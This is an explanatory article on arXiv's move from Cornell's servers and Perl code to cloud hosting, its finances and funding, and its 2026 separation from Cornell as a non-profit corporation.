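Authors, moderators and readers depend on software that dates from arXiv's early years and on servers at Cornell. arXiv has been replacing both since 2023, largely with grant money. It left Cornell in July 2026, partly to raise more money.

### The old system

arXiv's older code is in Perl, a programming language popular in the 1990s that few newcomers now learn. It ran on machines at Cornell's IT facility in Ithaca, New York, so arXiv could add capacity only by buying and maintaining more hardware. Trouble at the facility also took arXiv down. Its local service provider had several major outages in 2019, according to the *2020 roadmap*.

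arXiv keeps its core information in a single database. When that database is unavailable, authors can't submit papers, moderators can't moderate them, and nobody can endorse a newcomer.

arXiv had tried to modernise before. In 2017 it started a project called arXiv-NG, for "next generation", with $450,000 from the Sloan Foundation. The plan, as the *2019 update* described it, was to replace the old system piece by piece instead of building a new one and switching over. After the outages, arXiv decided to move some old services to the cloud, starting with export.arxiv.org, the copy of the site that it sets aside for automated downloads. In the *Annual Report 2023*, its technical director, Charles Frankston, still wrote that arXiv had "reached the limits of the legacy system".

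Most of the load on the computers comes from readers. The site averaged 200,000 hits an hour in 2023, while even the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 averaged only 56 an hour. A submission takes more computing than a page view, because arXiv has to turn the author's files into a PDF and run its checks, and many authors probably submit just before the daily deadline. Still, about one paper a minute is not much for modern computers. Ageing machines and code that was hard to change were probably a bigger problem than the number of papers.

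### Moving the services one at a time

In 2022 arXiv proposed arXiv-CE ("Cloud Edition"), a project to rewrite its old Perl code in Python and to rent computers from a cloud company instead of using Cornell's. Work began in earnest in 2023, when the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, paid for three developers, a documentation specialist and a project manager.

arXiv gradually moved PDF downloads, abstracts, listings and search to the cloud first, as it explained in *Served from the cloud*, and left accounts and submissions for later. A small banner marked some of the pages from the new servers so that staff could trace faults. By the end of 2023, arXiv served all browsing and downloads from the cloud. The company Fastly donated the use of its delivery network, which keeps copies of pages on servers near readers.

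Some of this traffic comes from programs, and the figure of 200,000 hits an hour counts them together with people. arXiv can avoid paying for the largest downloads, because anyone who copies the collection from its Amazon storage pays Amazon for the transfer. According to an account that the mathematician John Baez (2026) quoted in an online discussion, TIB, the German national library of science and technology, paid about 900 euros to copy 2.7 million items. Storage space is not arXiv's difficulty either, since the files came to just under 10 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

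arXiv also built tools for its staff and moderators. The main one is arXiv Check, a moderation portal that it developed in 2023 and planned to launch fully in 2024. Moderators can use it to place and release holds. A lock stops two people from overwriting each other's work, and a check mark shows which papers a colleague has already looked at. Other software flags worrying words and text that overlaps with existing papers.

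In September 2025 arXiv introduced Submission 1.5, a streamlined process for uploading papers. In October 2026 Boboris (2026) listed it among the completed parts of arXiv-CE and described the whole project as almost finished. The Simons money, the project's first large gift, covered three budget years from July 2023, so it should have run out in June 2026, four months before arXiv was ready to move its database.

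### The database migration

arXiv scheduled the database move for Wednesday 28 October 2026, from 7:00 to 12:00 New York time. Everything that requires a login would be unavailable for those five hours, but people could go on reading and searching. arXiv also planned to skip that evening's announcement and release two days' papers together on Thursday.

The move almost certainly went ahead, though the evidence is indirect. On the day, arXiv's *Operational Status* page showed that users could not log in or submit because of a planned outage. By 6 November arXiv was accepting submissions, according to *Attention Authors* (Boboris, 2026). Neither that notice nor a second one with the same title, published on 25 November (Boboris, 2026), mentions the migration. The site would also have reopened if the engineers had run into trouble and gone back to the old database. However, a second attempt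 would need another outage, and the later notice lists only holiday delays.

Boboris (2026), in *Scheduled Database Maintenance*, described moving the database as the first step, with the rest of arXiv's services to follow. These presumably include the submission, moderation and account systems, which were not moved with the reading pages.

Once everything is in the cloud, arXiv can rent more capacity as it grows. Boboris also expects automated backups, faster recovery after a failure and simpler maintenance, because all the systems will be in one place. Cloud companies have outages too, but arXiv would no longer depend on one ageing facility.

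Cloud hosting helps the moderators much less, because people still have to judge papers and settle appeals. arXiv's staff has also grown more slowly than its workload. In 2023, arXiv had 21 employees, or one for every 827 submissions a month. By spring 2026 it had about 27, according to Research Information, or one for about every 1,500 submissions in September. Many of them are engineers. In 2023, only the scientific director, five other employees and some part-time students handled papers and user support.

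The move could help moderators by giving engineers who no longer maintain old machines more time to build moderation tools. arXiv introduced the cap on submissions partly to gain time for such tools, but they may not reduce moderators' workload quickly. If arXiv Check launched on schedule, moderators already had it during the 2026 surge, and arXiv still needed the cap.

### Why income does not follow volume

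arXiv is free to use, so each additional paper adds work but no income. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 June 2025, arXiv spent about $6.7 million and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell helped cover the deficit and gave $819,000 of in-kind support, as Science (2026) reported.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and membership fees | 1.27 | 1.66 |
| Grants and other sponsored funding | 0.53 | 3.67 |
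| Cornell's support in kind | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Other income | | 0.25 |
| Total income | 2.69 | 6.41 |
| Total spending | 3.36 | 6.71 |
| Deficit | 0.67 | 0.30 |

arXiv's spending doubled in two years, and grants supplied more than four-fifths of the extra income. Gifts and membership fees rose by only 31%. In fiscal 2023 it had covered its deficit from its own reserves.

More than 270 organisations, many of them universities and library consortia, support arXiv by paying membership fees of up to $10,000 a year. These fees brought in $742,000 in fiscal 2023. Even if 270 members all paid the maximum, the total would be $2.7 million, or 40% of what arXiv spent in fiscal 2025. The fee depends on how many papers an institution's researchers submit, so this income can rise a little as submissions grow. But membership is voluntary, and papers from people without an institution bring in no fees.

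Most of the spending that grows with volume is on people. Personnel cost $3.5 million in fiscal 2025, compared with $287,000 for technical services. Cloud hosting probably comes under technical services. If so, arXiv could double its use of the cloud and add only about 4% to its costs.

arXiv spent about $22 per submission in calendar 2023 and probably between $21 and $27 in fiscal 2025, so spending per paper did not change much. Because arXiv's budgets run from July to June, the 2023 figure combines half of the spending in fiscal 2023 with half of the budget for fiscal 2024, which arXiv was keeping to halfway through the year. That gives about $4.5 million for 208,493 submissions. The fiscal 2025 range assumes that the monthly average was between the 20,569 submissions of September 2024 and the roughly 26,000 of September 2025.

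These averages include Cornell's overheads and sponsored projects, some of which have little to do with processing papers. Without them, the range for fiscal 2025 falls to between $13 and $17. None of these figures include the moderators' unpaid time. The averages also do not show what one more paper costs, since a disputed paper takes far more staff time than a sound one.

At the pace of September 2026, arXiv would receive about 484,000 submissions a year. At $22 each, they would cost $10.7 million, more than the $8.8 million arXiv budgeted for fiscal 2026. ArXiv could spend less per paper, but then each employee and volunteer would have to handle more papers.

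### The large gifts and grants

Four rounds of funding account for most of the new money:

- In 2023 the Simons Foundation gave $5 million over three years to move arXiv to the cloud and modernise its code.
- The US National Science Foundation granted another $5 million in 2023, spread over five years. Much of it goes directly to Cornell computer scientists who are developing better ways to find papers, and some pays for work on access for disabled readers.
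- In 2025 Schmidt Sciences and NASA gave $7 million, which Boboris credited with helping to modernise arXiv's technology.
- In September 2026 Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and Siegel Family Endowment committed $17.2 million over three to five years. The purposes that Boboris (2026) listed include general operations and technical work on managing AI-generated content.

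The last commitment is worth between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year, or 51% to 86% of what arXiv spent in fiscal 2025. It covers general operations, so arXiv can use it for routine work that grows with submissions, such as answering support tickets. Much of the National Science Foundation's grant does not go to arXiv's own staff.

Ivan Oransky, an adviser to the Simons Foundation, told Physics Today (2026) in May that arXiv had raised enough to cover all its expected needs for its first three years as a non-profit. Those expectations may already be out of date. In March, Morrisett predicted that arXiv would receive more than 300,000 submissions in 2026, an average of more than 25,000 a month. September's submissions were about 60% above that monthly average.

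### Independence from Cornell

On 1 July 2026 arXiv became a separate non-profit corporation, arXiv, Inc. Its leaders had come to think it no longer belonged inside a university. Ginsparg told Physics Today that a university exists mainly to serve its own students, staff and alumni, and that running a free exchange for scientists on this scale is not central to that purpose.

The question became more urgent because Cornell was cutting its own budget under pressure from the Trump administration, and Morrisett said that Cornell Tech, the New York campus that oversaw arXiv, could not go on covering the deficits. The connection with Cornell also put off some donors, especially in Europe and Asia, who did not want to send a cheque to an American university and hope that it reached arXiv. Morrisett added that universities are not used to paying what good software engineers cost. Two other large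 preprint servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had left Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for a new non-profit in 2025, for similar reasons.

Little changed for users, who can still use arXiv for free and submit papers in the same way. The advisory councils remain in place, and the New York staff still work in Cornell Tech's offices. But arXiv now has to arrange and pay for much of the administration that Cornell used to provide, so some of its new funding will go toward replacing that support.

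arXiv's first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, started on 17 August. She has a doctorate in chemistry and was previously chief publishing officer at AIP Publishing, which belongs to the American Institute of Physics. She reports to a board of eight, whose names Price (2026) reproduced from arXiv's announcement. Three of them work at Cornell and two at the Simons Foundation. The other three come from the University of Tokyo, the University of Barcelona and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste.

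Cornell and the Simons Foundation set up the corporation, appointed the first board and will keep a formal role as its founding members for up to five years. The board may add four directors. If all four came from elsewhere, people from the two founding institutions would no longer have a majority.

### Worries about the new organisation

In March 2026, arXiv advertised for a chief executive at a salary of about $300,000, and mathematicians discussed the plan on a chat server for category theorists. Baez worried that this chief executive or a later one might act against arXiv's mission, and wondered whether they could sell arXiv to the commercial publisher Elsevier. Kevin Carlson replied that a chief executive answers to a board, which he believed has a legal duty to prevent that. Carlson mentioned OpenAI as a hypothetical buyer in a similar case, and Graham Manuell objected that OpenAI was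 a poor example for arguing that boards control chief executives.

arXiv's legal form gives it some protection. It has no shares, so nobody can take it over by buying them, and its charitable status restricts what the board can do with its assets. Neither would stop the board from making changes that users dislike. Evan Patterson was cautiously optimistic about new leadership anyway, because he thought arXiv's technology had stagnated and its moderation was opaque and hard to challenge.

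The advertised salary is about 4.5% of arXiv's spending in fiscal 2025, and more than twice the average cost of an employee. That is a lot for an organisation whose moderators are unpaid. The argument for the salary is that arXiv has to hire from publishers and technology companies, and that a good fundraiser could bring in far more than $300,000 a year. arXiv announced the $17.2 million commitment five weeks after Lewis started, but this isn't evidence for that argument, because Oransky had already said in May that the Simons Foundation and two others had made long-term commitments.

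Reliance on a few donors is a more serious risk. The Simons Foundation has funded arXiv since 2011, helped found the new corporation and has two people on its board. Its support is secure for at least five years, according to Oransky, and arXiv hopes that independence will attract a wider range of donors. But when the latest commitments run out, between 2029 and 2031, arXiv will have to replace at least $3.4 million a year, twice what it received from all gifts and membership fees in fiscal 2025.

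If arXiv failed altogether, copies of its papers would survive. TIB made its copy for a "dark archive", which it keeps closed to the public and could open if arXiv went down. TIB would first have to settle the rights, because most authors have given only arXiv permission to distribute their papers. In 2026 arXiv also signed agreements with two outside preservation services.
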